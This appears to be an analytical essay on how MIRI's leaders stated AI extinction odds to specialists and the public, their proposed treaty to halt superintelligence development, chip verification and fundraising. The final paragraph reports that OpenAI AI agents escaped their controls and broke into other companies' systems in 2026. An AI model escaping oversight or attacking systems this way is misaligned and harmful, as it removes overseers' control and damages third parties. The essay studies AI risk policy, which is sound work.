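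The same blogger thought the plan might work anyway. He wrote that more than two thirds of Americans with an opinion about AI were against it, often for reasons unrelated to extinction, and that the right book might turn this dislike into a political demand. He considered this unlikely to succeed and preferred to work on modest goals, such as making AI companies more open. He would also have said much less about bombing data centres, because hostile critics love to quote that part. The authors made the bombing passages impossible to miss, in keeping with MIRI's decision the year before not to soften its message.

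Others thought the treaty was too weak for the danger the book describes. A critic on a discussion forum argued that anyone who really believed the book would want a world government, or would hunt down everyone who knew how to build AI and refused to live without technology. He doubted that even these measures would succeed, and suspected that a workable plan would have to make AI unprofitable. The authors would answer that most researchers obey the law and that the rest would have to work without colleagues or funding. They hope to slow the remaining research enough for inspectors to keep up.

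Some readers worry that the treaty would give governments too much power. In the supplement's *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. This is a fair answer about chips, since few people own a data centre, but it is less convincing about research. Under the draft treaty, officials could decide which ideas computer scientists may publish or teach, and people who used to work on those ideas would be tracked. The draft does try to protect people who report violations, including by offering them and their families asylum.

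### Cheating and doubts about extinction

Several readers expected governments to sign a treaty and then cheat. A commenter under the blogger's review predicted that both the United States and China would build secret data centres. Another replied that each country would struggle to hide them from the other's intelligence services, even before inspectors arrived.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a country has no reason to break a ban on superintelligence if its leaders understand that a superintelligence would kill them too. They accept that a reckless government might try to build one if it believed this carried a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they think those odds are wildly wrong.

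Their answer depends on how sure a government is. Suppose its leaders think a superintelligence has a chance q of killing everyone and would otherwise bring their country a benefit worth G. If they count extinction as a loss worth L, building one looks worthwhile to them when:

(1 − q) × G > q × L, or q < G / (G + L)

Leaders who consider extinction nine times as bad as the benefit of superintelligence is good would gamble on building it whenever they put the chance of extinction below 10%. A government that thought the chance was close to 100% would not build it. One that put it at 5% might still sign a treaty, because it would rather nobody built a superintelligence than see a rival do it first, but it would also be tempted to cheat. The treaty is therefore most likely to last if leaders share the authors' near-certainty, which reviewers doubted more than any other part of the book.

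Kraus thought the book failed to settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what people would do before anyone built one. He suggested that researchers might use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. The authors reply that methods which work on a weak AI may fail on the first one able to kill everyone, but Kraus saw no reason to expect such a sharp divide between the two. He also thought the book's story of an AI takeover underestimated how strongly people would react to job losses, fraud or an unexplained plague along the way.

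Clara Collier made a similar complaint in her 2025 review for the magazine *Asterisk*. She thought the strict control of chips followed from particular beliefs that the book did too little to defend, such as the belief that the danger would come from a single superintelligence that other systems couldn't keep in check. In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, a sympathetic blogger found the book's authors sincere and became more worried about extinction, but remained unconvinced and put the chance of catastrophe below 25%.

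None of these doubts is a reason to ignore the danger. Kraus wrote that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, and a person can want a treaty without being sure that everyone would otherwise die. But leaders who share his doubts would be less dependable partners than the book assumes. The book also has an answer to this, which is that the great powers could threaten any country that tried to cheat. That might restrain a small country, but it would be much harder to restrain the United States or China, which would have to do much of the enforcing.

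### Whether the hope is overdone

The Texas ethics reviewers thought the book was too optimistic about governments, and Yudkowsky's own writing from 2021 and 2022 supports their view. The book has answers to the practical objections, such as the difficulty of finding data centres, but it offers much less evidence that governments would want to look for them.

Kraus doubted that Yudkowsky had become more hopeful. He began his review with the "Death with Dignity" post and wrote that Yudkowsky's pessimism had "remained stable" since then. He also recalled that Yudkowsky had once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. If that was an overall forecast, the combined chance of surviving in any way, including through a halt, was at most 0.5%. In the earlier example, the chance of survival with a halt was 60%, so the chance of a halt would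 have to be below 1% (0.5% / 60% ≈ 0.8%).

Kraus does not say when Yudkowsky gave this figure or whether it was conditional on nobody stopping AI development. If it was, it is consistent with the book. But if Yudkowsky meant it as an overall forecast and still believed it in September 2025, he was telling general readers that a halt was "genuinely doable" while privately giving it less than a 1% chance.

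## What the authors told specialists and the public

The 99.5% that Yudkowsky gave Kevin Roose is one of many forecasts he and his colleagues have made since 2014, some as percentages and others only in words.

| Date | Speaker | Audience | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Soares | *Financial Times* readers | Chance that people program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI | 5% |
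| Some time after 2014 | Soares | Colleagues | Humanity's chance of success | Double digits, then lower again |
| About 2021 | Five MIRI researchers | Rob Bensinger, for a survey | Chance of failure | 66%, 70%, 70%, 96%, 98% |
| April 2022 | Yudkowsky | LessWrong | Chance of survival | "0%" |
| March 2023 | Yudkowsky | Twitter | Whether everyone dies | "I expect that we all die" |
| January 2024 | Bourgon | MIRI's followers | Whether policy work succeeds | "very unlikely to save us" |
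| February and August 2025 | Soares, Yudkowsky and four others | MIRI's website, then LessWrong | Chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response soon | Above 90% |
| By September 2025 | Yudkowsky | Kevin Roose | Chance that he dies because of AI | 99.5% |
| September 2025 | Soares | A foreign-policy podcast | Chance that AI kills everyone | Other people's 25% is too low |
| October 2025 | Soares | A general podcast | Whether AI kills him and everyone he loves | "I expect it to" |
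| May 2026 | Bourgon | The same general podcast | Chance that building superintelligence goes very badly | 25% on some days, 75% or more on others |
| May 2026 | Bourgon | The same general podcast | Chance that people lose control of superintelligence | "maybe in the high double digits" |
| Autumn 2026 | Soares | A podcast about AI | Chance that humanity is gone within ten years | Above 50% |

A graph of the last column would be meaningless because Soares's 5% was a chance of success, while the survey answers were chances of failure. Bensinger quoted those answers in 2022, without repeating the question, to show that not everyone at MIRI thought success was extremely unlikely. Only five of MIRI's researchers had replied, and he warned that the whole team might be much more or much less pessimistic than those five.

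The conditions differ too. The figure above 90% assumes that governments do not respond strongly. Suppose someone accepts 90% for that case, sees a 30% chance of a halt, and thinks a halt would still leave a 40% chance of disaster. Their overall estimate is:

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%

This person could write 90% in an essay and say 75% in an interview on the same day, and mean both.

Soares's latest figure is much lower than Yudkowsky's 99.5%, but part of the difference may come from its ten-year limit. If the risk were the same every year, a 50% chance of extinction within ten years would mean 75% within twenty and almost 88% within thirty.

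Two reports of the same conversation give different versions of one answer from Soares. In Gioino's account, Soares put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left above 50%, with no condition. In Kiến Thức's Vietnamese report, *Cựu kỹ sư Google cảnh báo AI có thể diệt vong*, this is the chance if nobody brings AI under control. Only the first version takes into account the possibility of a halt.

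People may also adjust the risk estimates they give to suit their audience. Soares accused others of this in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Spencer Greenberg. He said Geoffrey Hinton tells world leaders the risk is at least 10%, though Hinton has put his personal estimate nearer 50% and lowers it partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree. He also said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives figures of 5% to 25% on podcasts but sounds much milder before Congress. Soares thinks many people are alarmed but don't want to sound alarmist.

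None of these answers estimates the chance of a halt, which we would need to know whether political hope had grown. Soares put the chance of success at 5% in 2014 and at least 10% for a while after that, and in 2026 he gave humanity less than an even chance of lasting ten years. Those figures are consistent with his hope having multiplied since 2014 or hardly changed. His qualitative statements are more useful, especially those he made to different audiences within a few months.

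### The case for courage

In June 2025, three months before the book came out, Soares urged people who already worried about AI to say what they really believed, "loudly and often", above all if they worked in policy. He wrote this in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), which he also posted on LessWrong. He thought listeners would treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seemed ashamed of it, but would be more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treated the threat as obvious.

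He described a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest warning was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they feared something much worse, that AI would improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe out humanity. They thought this could start in as little as three years.

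Soares was criticising what people said rather than how they said it, and he accepted that sounding arrogant can cause a backlash. His main example was SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to talk openly about extinction and ask for much stronger rules. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it.

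A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid. Senator Ted Cruz had complained that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance that it would protect established companies from new competitors. Soares inferred that politicians thought the argument was about an ordinary industry. He added that people who expect everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, so the modest request made the drafters look as if they were hiding something. He admitted that he and his friend had each found support for what they already believed, so the bill's failure couldn't settle their disagreement.

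He thought the response to the book was better evidence. He and Yudkowsky had asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. People they could reach only through distant connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also responded well. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 told him the endorsements had slightly unsettled their view of the Overton window, but they still doubted that bluntness would have worked in 2023.

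Soares was open about how selective this evidence was. Few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction had answered. Most people who worked in AI and most elected officials had declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none of them would endorse it in public.

The endorsements are evidence that well-informed people will listen, but much weaker evidence that they support a halt. A retired official risks little by praising a book, and someone can find the danger important without wanting a treaty. The silence in Congress is a bigger problem for MIRI's plan, because politicians would have to support a treaty publicly to ratify it.

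The closest Soares came to evidence about a halt was a remark by Vance, by then vice president. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI develops very fast, and an interviewer asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going. Some of Soares's friends took this to mean Vance was intent on racing, but Soares was encouraged that he had engaged with the real problem. Soares had also found some hope in a podcast on which Cruz asked Elon Musk, rather dismissively, about killer robots annihilating humanity.

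Both readings of Vance are reasonable, but Soares may have been too ready to see good signs, since he found them in a hesitant answer and a dismissive question. In October 2022 he had told the same forum that even an alarming accident would do little to change policy. The audience was largely the same in 2025, so his more hopeful reading probably reflects a change in what he believed.

He said he had changed his mind after noticing that the message was working, for instance in private meetings with elected officials in Washington, and had told Yudkowsky that the time was ripe. A few weeks before the courage essay, he had announced the book to LessWrong in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, writing that the response to early drafts had given him "a glimmer of hope". In June he saw "a real chance" that politicians, journalists and ordinary people would take the danger of extinction seriously by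 the end of the year. After that, he wrote, humanity might decide to do something else, "and maybe we won't all die".

Soares told specialists about his new political hope and named the events that had caused it, as the belief explanation predicts. But in both posts he also asked them to pre-order the book. In 2022 Yudkowsky had used the forum to tell colleagues that their plans would fail. By 2025 Soares wanted its readers to help with a campaign, so he had a reason to encourage specialists as well as the public.

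Commenters on LessWrong also questioned the advice itself. One agreed that people shouldn't seem ashamed of their views, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to the audience. Another took Soares to be arguing that people feel uncomfortable contradicting everyone around them and mistake that discomfort for evidence that listeners will react badly. If this is right, cautious advocates would seldom discover their error, because they would never try being blunt.

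In his *Book review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Scott Alexander observed that MIRI and the people who prefer gradual reform each say what they honestly believe, and each conveniently think their own message is also better public relations. Soares knew that his argument for courage was open to the same suspicion. People regularly told him that he was an idealist trying to escape a choice between being honest and being effective.

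### What Soares told the public

Greenberg released his interview with Soares on 16 October 2025. They must have recorded it before the book came out on 16 September, because Soares still spoke of the book as forthcoming. The recording was therefore made no more than three months after the courage essay.

Greenberg asked Soares whether he felt afraid that AI would kill him and everyone he loved. Soares said, "I expect it to." He said he didn't feel afraid all the time, because he had done much of his mourning in 2012, when he realised that humanity has a hard time with such challenges. He said he would be very surprised if people built superintelligence in the next five to twenty years and it went well. Most of his hope came from "humanity backing off".

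He was more encouraging about whether that could happen. He thought people were starting to recognise the problem, and said, "I think we're getting there." He said stopping would be easy today and might still be easy in a year, but would get harder with time. He asked listeners to call their representatives and to object whenever anyone described the race as inevitable. He also described how a halt could happen without a treaty. If every country realised that it couldn't let any other build superintelligence, they might all sabotage each other's leading projects, which would buy time in much the same way.

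Soares said openly that he expected little from alignment research, though some of MIRI's defenders had suggested calling alignment unsolved without saying how hopeless he found it. He compared today's researchers to alchemists in the year 1100 who had to turn lead into gold or everyone would die. Physicists can now make gold in a nuclear reactor, so the task was never impossible, but nobody in 1100 should have been looking for the best available alchemist. Soares wanted people to make adult humans more intelligent instead, with or without a halt. MIRI had put this view in a footnote in 2024, and he now gave it to a general audience without being asked.

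Soares spoke to a different audience in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a podcast that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace released on 25 September. The host, Jon Bateman, expected many of his listeners to work in foreign policy. He told Soares that international negotiations are painful even over fishing, and asked how interested the United States and China were in a halt.

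Soares answered that it "isn't very high", mostly because people hadn't noticed the problem. He said many policymakers had only encountered AI as a chatbot that makes silly mistakes, and didn't know about the race towards superintelligence. But some elected officials were frightened, and a few members of the House of Representatives had begun to say so in the previous few months. He thought there might be much more appetite once people understood. He said Chinese officials had signalled some openness to working together, but accepted that this didn't guarantee they would act.

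Bateman said that one obstacle would remain even if everyone understood the danger, because a freeze would leave the United States in front, China a little behind and every other country at the bottom. Soares replied that these countries could still catch up on present uses such as self-driving cars, and that the United States could let them use its chips remotely. That would share the economic benefits of existing AI, but it wouldn't remove the leader's advantage in military uses, which governments may care about more.

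Near the end, Soares described how countries had banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, then said, "I'm not here saying we're going to die." He meant that he was asking people to deal with a problem together, as they had before. Taken alone, the remark is hard to reconcile with what he told Greenberg. He made both statements to outsiders within weeks of each other, so the difference between specialists and the public can't explain the contrast. Soares probably chose gentler words for diplomats, or Greenberg asked a more personal question. He didn't comfort Bateman for long, either. When Bateman hoped that alignment research would outpace AI's growing abilities, Soares told him that he had no hope in it.

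| | To LessWrong, up to June 2025 | To podcast listeners, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Will everyone die? | "maybe we won't all die" | "I expect it to" |
| Do politicians want to act? | Some worry in private, but none would endorse the book | Appetite for a halt "isn't very high" |
| Is this changing? | "a glimmer of hope" | "I think we're getting there" |

Soares told specialists and the public much the same thing about politics, which was that few leaders were ready to act, but more of them were beginning to understand, and a halt could follow. He was bleaker with the public about the likely outcome. This may have been because Greenberg asked him directly, whereas he didn't have to include a forecast in an essay meant to rally supporters. Still, he was willing to tell a general audience that he expected to die, in the same months that he was promoting a book with a hopeful last chapter.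 If his message had changed only because his audience did, we would expect him to have despaired among specialists and reassured the public.

### Two more comparisons

Soares and Yudkowsky also gave specialists and the public the same text. With four colleagues they wrote MIRI's introductory essay, *The Problem*, which appeared on its website in February 2025, and in August they posted it on LessWrong. *The Problem* says that extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent it. The first four of its five key points are about AI itself, and the last, on policy, gives no odds that governments will act. MIRI described the essay to LessWrong as an introduction, which isn't where a specialist would look for the authors' private odds, but they evidently saw no need to give the forum a more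 pessimistic version.

The other comparison comes from autumn 2026. On 16 September, the first anniversary of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a post for LessWrong with Duncan Sabien. They gave away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and said they needed everyone's help. At about the same time, Soares gave his ten-year estimate on the journalist Nicholas Thompson's podcast. According to Kiến Thức, he also said people could still stop the race if they acted in time. He recommended C.S. Lewis's 1948 essay "On Living in an Atomic Age", about how to live under a threat to everyone, and said people could lead meaningful lives while helping to reduce the danger.

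In both years the public heard that the odds were bad and that people could still change them. In 2022 Yudkowsky had told LessWrong readers not to set their hearts on survival, but the anniversary post, which he signed, called on readers of the same forum to keep fighting. The change is partly one of tone, since he had never told them to stop fighting. A move from specialists to general readers can't explain it, because both posts were addressed to LessWrong.

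### Bourgon's gradual path to an agreement

When he spoke to Greenberg in May 2026, Bourgon was less pessimistic than Soares and more cautious about politics. Asked whether superintelligence was almost certain to end badly, he said that on some days he would put the chance at 75% or more, and on more optimistic days at 25%, because people would probably figure something out. He said a 25% chance of a crash would be enough to worry someone about to board a plane, and that for all of civilisation he considered anything close to double digits unacceptable.

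These figures are hard to fit with the essay's estimate of more than 90%. Greenberg asked what would happen if people built such systems, and on that reading Bourgon was simply less pessimistic than the essay. His remark about figuring something out suggests that he may also have been counting the chance that governments intervene. If so, and if the risk without a halt is at least 90%, then:

P(disaster) ≥ 0.9 × (1 − P(halt)), so P(halt) ≥ 1 − P(disaster) / 0.9

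An overall risk of 75% requires at least a 17% chance of a halt, and a risk of 25% requires at least a 72% chance. Both chances would have to be higher in practice, because a halt might not save everyone. Bourgon told Greenberg that the political will for a halt didn't exist and that he didn't know how to create it, so it's unlikely that he thought a halt was 72% likely. He probably disagreed with the figure in the essay, which he hadn't helped write, or was speaking loosely. Later in the conversation he called loss of control a very serious possibility, "maybe in the high double digits", which is closer to his estimate on his worse days.

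Talking to policymakers gave him some hope. When he explained that AI companies planned to automate their own research and use the resulting systems to solve the safety problems they couldn't solve themselves, many replied that this sounded crazy. He didn't think Trump had spent much time on the arguments, but he pointed out that Trump likes making deals and can change his positions. He thought that if Trump came to believe in the danger, an agreement with Xi Jinping to protect the world might appeal to him.

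Bourgon also compared the present with the 1950s, when many clever people expected a nuclear war. Two world wars had come in quick succession, and more countries were likely to get the bomb. He said that people were right to be afraid and that humanity needed luck, but it survived and negotiated limits. He gave some of the credit to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. As he understood it, the film depressed Ronald Reagan for two weeks and helped persuade him to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. Bourgon admitted that it helped those negotiations that everyone had seen what nuclear weapons did to two cities, while there is no superintelligence people can point to and fear.

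Most of his forecast was about the steps between the present and a halt. He thought it unrealistic to expect governments to go straight from ignoring the problem to negotiating MIRI's treaty, so he proposed a sequence:

1. The American and Chinese governments set up regular official talks about AI.
2. They agree not to let companies release models with dangerous abilities, such as expert-level hacking, for anyone to download.
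3. They tell each other about their AI systems and hardware, and give notice before certain training runs.
4. They get better at tracking chips and data centres.
5. If they come to fear losing control of AI, they gather the chips into data centres that both sides monitor, and stop training more capable systems.

The second step is meant to serve both countries' interests even before either believes that AI could cause extinction. Bourgon argued that China values stability and that neither government wants criminals to have such tools, but that neither has much reason to hold back unless the other does. Each could check fairly easily whether the other was keeping its promise, because a model that anyone can download is hard to hide. He noted that the two countries had already agreed to keep AI out of decisions to fire nuclear weapons.

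The plan's main weakness is how long it would take. Bourgon didn't think there were 10 or 20 years to build trust slowly, and the early steps wouldn't stop anyone from training a more powerful model. Those steps could also make governments feel that they had dealt with the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares had declined to recommend preparing for a shutdown instead of starting one. Bourgon wanted the same final agreement as they did, but saw smaller agreements as the way to reach it. He explains in more detail than they do how political hope could come true, and is more open about how little progress anyone has made.

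Bourgon said that many so-called doomers are really the optimists. In his view, the people who call the race inevitable have given up on politics and are hoping for luck, while MIRI believes that humanity can still choose a wiser path. This describes the difference between technical and political hope well, but Bourgon didn't say that humanity would choose that path.

### Where the record is too thin

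Bourgon's statements can't be compared the way Soares's can, because he made them more than two years apart. In January 2024, he explained MIRI's strategy to specialists and called policy work very unlikely to save humanity. His more hopeful tone in 2026 could come from the change of audience or from events in between.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, donors questioned MIRI about its plans. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, someone replying for MIRI said its past was a poor guide to its future because it intended to try things unlike anything it had done before. They cited the book as some evidence that MIRI could succeed at unfamiliar work. That might reassure donors about MIRI's competence, but it isn't a forecast of what governments will do.

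Some of Soares's other public appearances left little written record. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, announced Soares's February talk at the University of Texas at Austin the day before and predicted an "extremely lively" discussion, but the announcement doesn't cover what Soares said there. The American Conservative's summary of its interview, *Nate Soares Warns of Superintelligent AI*, mentions his argument that success by the AI companies would probably end humanity, but not the chance of stopping them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes his March 2026 episode in similar terms, with the host summarising the book as a warning that the present path will almost certainly end the species. People who saw only these notices would have read about the threat but not about any hope of averting it, whatever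 Soares said in the conversations.

Yudkowsky is harder to judge than Soares. He and Soares both signed the essay, the book and the anniversary post, so these don't show how hopeful Yudkowsky would have sounded by himself. The figure he gave Roose is his alone, but it has no date or clear condition, so it can't be compared with anything he told specialists. Soares also told Clearer Thinking that Yudkowsky had written the book somewhat more for policymakers, while he himself had written it somewhat more for a broad audience.

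## What MIRI did, and how its message moved with events

MIRI's budget and hiring are a useful check on its statements. Yudkowsky and Soares could easily tell an audience they had hopes they didn't have, but it would be harder for them to spend millions of dollars a year on a belief they didn't hold.

People spend money where they think it will help most, though, and that may be on a plan they expect to fail. In the later version of the earlier example, survival is 60% likely with a halt and 0.5% likely without one. If MIRI could raise the chance of a halt by one percentage point, it would gain:

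0.01 × (60% − 0.5%) ≈ 0.6 points of survival

For the same gain, researchers would have to more than double the chance of survival without a halt, from 0.5% to about 1.2%. The better use of money depends on how much a given sum can raise each chance, so politics can be the better choice even if a halt is unlikely. If MIRI moved its money into politics, it probably thought influencing governments was easier than making progress on alignment, though it may still have expected governments to do nothing.

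### Where the money and staff went

In an update for donors at the end of 2024, MIRI reported spending $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. It gave later figures when it next asked for money, in December 2025.

| Year | Spending | MIRI's situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Its staff was at its largest |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | It had cut back its alignment research |
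| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | It was hiring for communications and governance |
| 2025 | about $7.1 million | It published the book |
| 2026 | about $8 million (projected) | It planned to hire more people |

MIRI spent the least in the year of the "Death with Dignity" post. It had begun cutting its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, but didn't start moving into communications and governance until 2023. In between, it had lost confidence in one plan and not yet adopted another, and Yudkowsky sounded that way too. This order fits a loss of technical hope followed, after ChatGPT, by a new interest in politics. A new audience alone wouldn't explain why MIRI shrank its research two years before addressing that audience.

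At the end of 2025 MIRI still supported a small amount of alignment research. For 2026 it projected $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations, and it counted most of its governance work as research. The total is only slightly higher than in 2020, but MIRI now spends most of its programme money on trying to bring about a halt.

The communications team had two members at the start of 2024, Bensinger and Duleba. Bensinger had done most of the work alone since 2014. MIRI hired three more people that spring, and by December 2025 the team had about seven full-time employees, including Soares and Yudkowsky.

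Howe, one of the new writers, recalls in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that during the first year the staff agreed about the danger and the need for a global halt, but disagreed surprisingly often about what audiences think and how to persuade them. The senior people knew all the ways that clever readers in their own circles misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to ordinary people. Each group doubted that the other's approach would work, and by spring 2024 Duleba thought the disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything. One writer, Joe Rogero, tried services that test messages quickly, while Duleba interviewed people who knew varying amounts about AI.

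All this is evidence that MIRI spent a good deal of staff time adapting its wording to its audience. But the people testing the messages already agreed on what they wanted to explain. Howe also wrote *Communications in Hard Mode*, the post about trying to sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants. He worried there that readers would mistake engaging prose for marketing and look for hidden motives, and he described his team as "barely in the persuasion business at all". This is an odd description of people whose stated aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI, but it helps explain why the new website was late, since the writers made many false starts while trying to be both approachable and precise.

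### The Technical Governance Team and its treaty

MIRI would have needed writers under either explanation, so its Technical Governance Team is better evidence of which one is right. The team works out how governments could enforce a halt. In 2024 and 2025 its members took part in the working groups for a European code of practice on AI. They also answer requests for comment from government agencies. Aaron Scher, a researcher on the team, spoke about verification to scientists who advise the UN Secretary-General. In 2026 a workshop at a machine-learning conference in Seoul accepted six of the team's papers. Very few of the book's readers will see this work, and MIRI would hardly need it just to sound hopeful.

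In late 2025 the team compared four ways the world might respond to increasingly capable AI and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. That November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, turned the draft treaty from the book's website into a longer proposal.

The governments that signed the treaty would want proof that the others were complying. Rogero explains in a memo for MIRI that it helps to know where AI chips are and how their owners use them. Inspectors could also estimate how many chips were missing by comparing the number at declared sites with the number factories had sold.

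How much a missing chip matters depends on how many others are missing with it. The time a hidden group needs for a training run is:

time = size of the run ÷ (number of chips × speed of one chip)

The table's figures are again based on H100 chips running at full speed. It compares the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations with a run a hundred times larger. The fuel estimates are scaled from the authors' mountain bunker example.

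| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Diesel needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | more than 3 years | a tenth of a truck |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | about 4 months | 1 truck |
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | 10 trucks |

A government with 1,000 hidden chips could therefore break the limit within two weeks, but it would need years for the larger run. Inspectors could safely lose track of a few chips as long as they found every large group, and large groups are easier to find because they use so much electricity. Better algorithms would weaken this protection. If a new method needed a tenth of the computing power, 1,000 hidden chips could do the work of 10,000.

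MIRI has described the agreement as a sample meant to show that governments could enact a global halt. The team's work is therefore partly persuasion too, and MIRI (2026) published a summary for general readers in May. The proposal makes it more plausible that leaders who wanted a halt could enforce one. It has much less bearing on whether leaders will want one, which was the weakest part of the book's case for hope.

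### Whether donors were paying for hope

MIRI may have become more hopeful in public because a hopeful message helps raise money. Donors prefer to support organisations that might succeed, and readers are more likely to recommend a book that gives them something to do.

The timing gives this suspicion some support. Donors had been generous in 2020 and 2021, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, so in 2022 Yudkowsky could say, without putting his colleagues' salaries at risk, that every plan was failing. By December 2025 MIRI expected its reserves to have fallen from about $16 million to $10 million in a year. MIRI (2025) asked for $6 million and assured donors that the situation was "not hopeless" and that humanity could still "hit the brakes".

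But MIRI had announced its new political hope in January 2024, when it was not short of money. At the end of that year it had enough money to last just over two years and told supporters that it didn't urgently need more. When a reader complained that the update gave donors few reasons to choose MIRI, a member of the communications team agreed that it was reasonable to wait for a proper appeal the following year. MIRI also warned that it didn't know how many people who had funded alignment research would fund communications and policy, and that it would have to scale back drastically if they didn't. It took some financial risk by changing its plans, although it thought the new strategy might be easier to fund because the case for it was simpler.

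MIRI told donors that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than the book earned, and that it expected no net income from sales. The authors still wanted to sell as many copies as possible, but mainly for influence.

The fundraiser went less well than MIRI had hoped. About 350 people gave just over $1.8 million, most of it after Christmas, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). A grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had promised to match the first $1.6 million, brought the total to about $3.4 million. More than half the donors were new, but the 155 who had given before provided 62% of the money.

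In January 2026 one donor gave $2.9 million to reach the target, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together they gave seven times as much as the other 350 donors combined. Someone giving that much can presumably ask MIRI's leaders what they really expect to happen, so an encouraging line in a public appeal probably mattered little.

The donations and the grant brought MIRI's funds, including its $10 million reserve, to about $26 million, more than three years' spending at the projected rate. If MIRI's statements became more hopeful later in 2026, a shortage of money was not the reason.

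### What MIRI told its supporters in the spring

If MIRI's hope depends on political events, its statements should grow more hopeful after good news and less after bad. In December 2025, MIRI told donors that its conversations with policymakers were noticeably more productive than a year earlier, and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. It added that nobody could yet tell how much action would follow, and that world leaders were still far from coordinating a response.

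The first months of 2026 brought more attention but little action. In January, Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress. In March, MIRI (2026) urged supporters to buy tickets for *The AI Doc*, a documentary it considered about as valuable as the book for alerting policymakers and the public. The film sold around 80,000 tickets in ten days, and its makers said it had already earned more than the average documentary earns in its whole run. But in June, MIRI told supporters that the film "certainly hasn't reached a critical mass".

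On 30 April, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online forum about the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation. He said there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate. He closed by saying that more people were becoming concerned, and that countries had worked together before on nuclear weapons and pandemics. MIRI quoted both the discouraging remark about the Senate and the encouraging close at length in its June newsletter to supporters.

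Anthropic gave MIRI another opening that month by saying it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI. Although Anthropic had endorsed only the option, MIRI told supporters that this was "an excellent time" to ask their representatives to support an international halt. MIRI had wanted a halt since 2024, so the announcement affected the timing of its request and gave supporters reason to expect a better hearing, but didn't change the request.

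### AI StopWatch

The June newsletter also announced AI StopWatch, a service where MIRI's writers publish daily AI news and commentary. They cover jobs, robots, privacy and poor-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI acknowledged that this might surprise long-time readers, but explained that people who don't yet worry about extinction might be "more inclined to engage" with its views on long-term risks if they had read its honest opinions on other subjects.

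This is the clearest case of MIRI choosing its material to suit an audience, and it made sense given what other campaigners were finding. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the Seismic Foundation, a group of former marketers who now work on AI safety, had found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. In the same article, Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute said that AI had put Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders on the same side. The four had recently endorsed a declaration with broad aims such as keeping humans in charge and making AI companies accountable.

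StopWatch fits awkwardly with Soares's essay on courage a year earlier, in which he criticised advocates for raising lesser dangers when they really feared extinction. MIRI's writers now hoped that coverage of jobs and privacy would lead readers to the subject of extinction. They still covered extinction openly, and they told their supporters exactly what they were trying to do. But a reader who came to StopWatch for news about privacy might take some time to discover that its writers feared extinction most.

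In this case MIRI changed which subjects it discussed first, but it didn't start giving better odds. StopWatch is therefore strong evidence that MIRI adapts to its audience, but very little evidence that it exaggerates hope.

### How MIRI responded to the events of the summer and autumn

AI company employees organised their own appeal in July. In an open letter, 1,224 of them asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The blogger thezvi, who reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wrote that it noticeably increased his hope that humanity would survive. He stressed that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown but weren't asking for one yet. Their request was close to the "off switch" MIRI had accepted as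 second best in January 2024.

That summer, AI agents at OpenAI also escaped their controls and broke into other companies' systems. Yudkowsky and Soares described this in "One Year Closer", their anniversary post of 16 September, which included the e-book giveaway. They wrote that OpenAI admitted to the July attacks only at the end of that month, and that outsiders learned in August how much worse things had been. Most of their recap for 2026 concerned what AI systems had done, and much of it was alarming.

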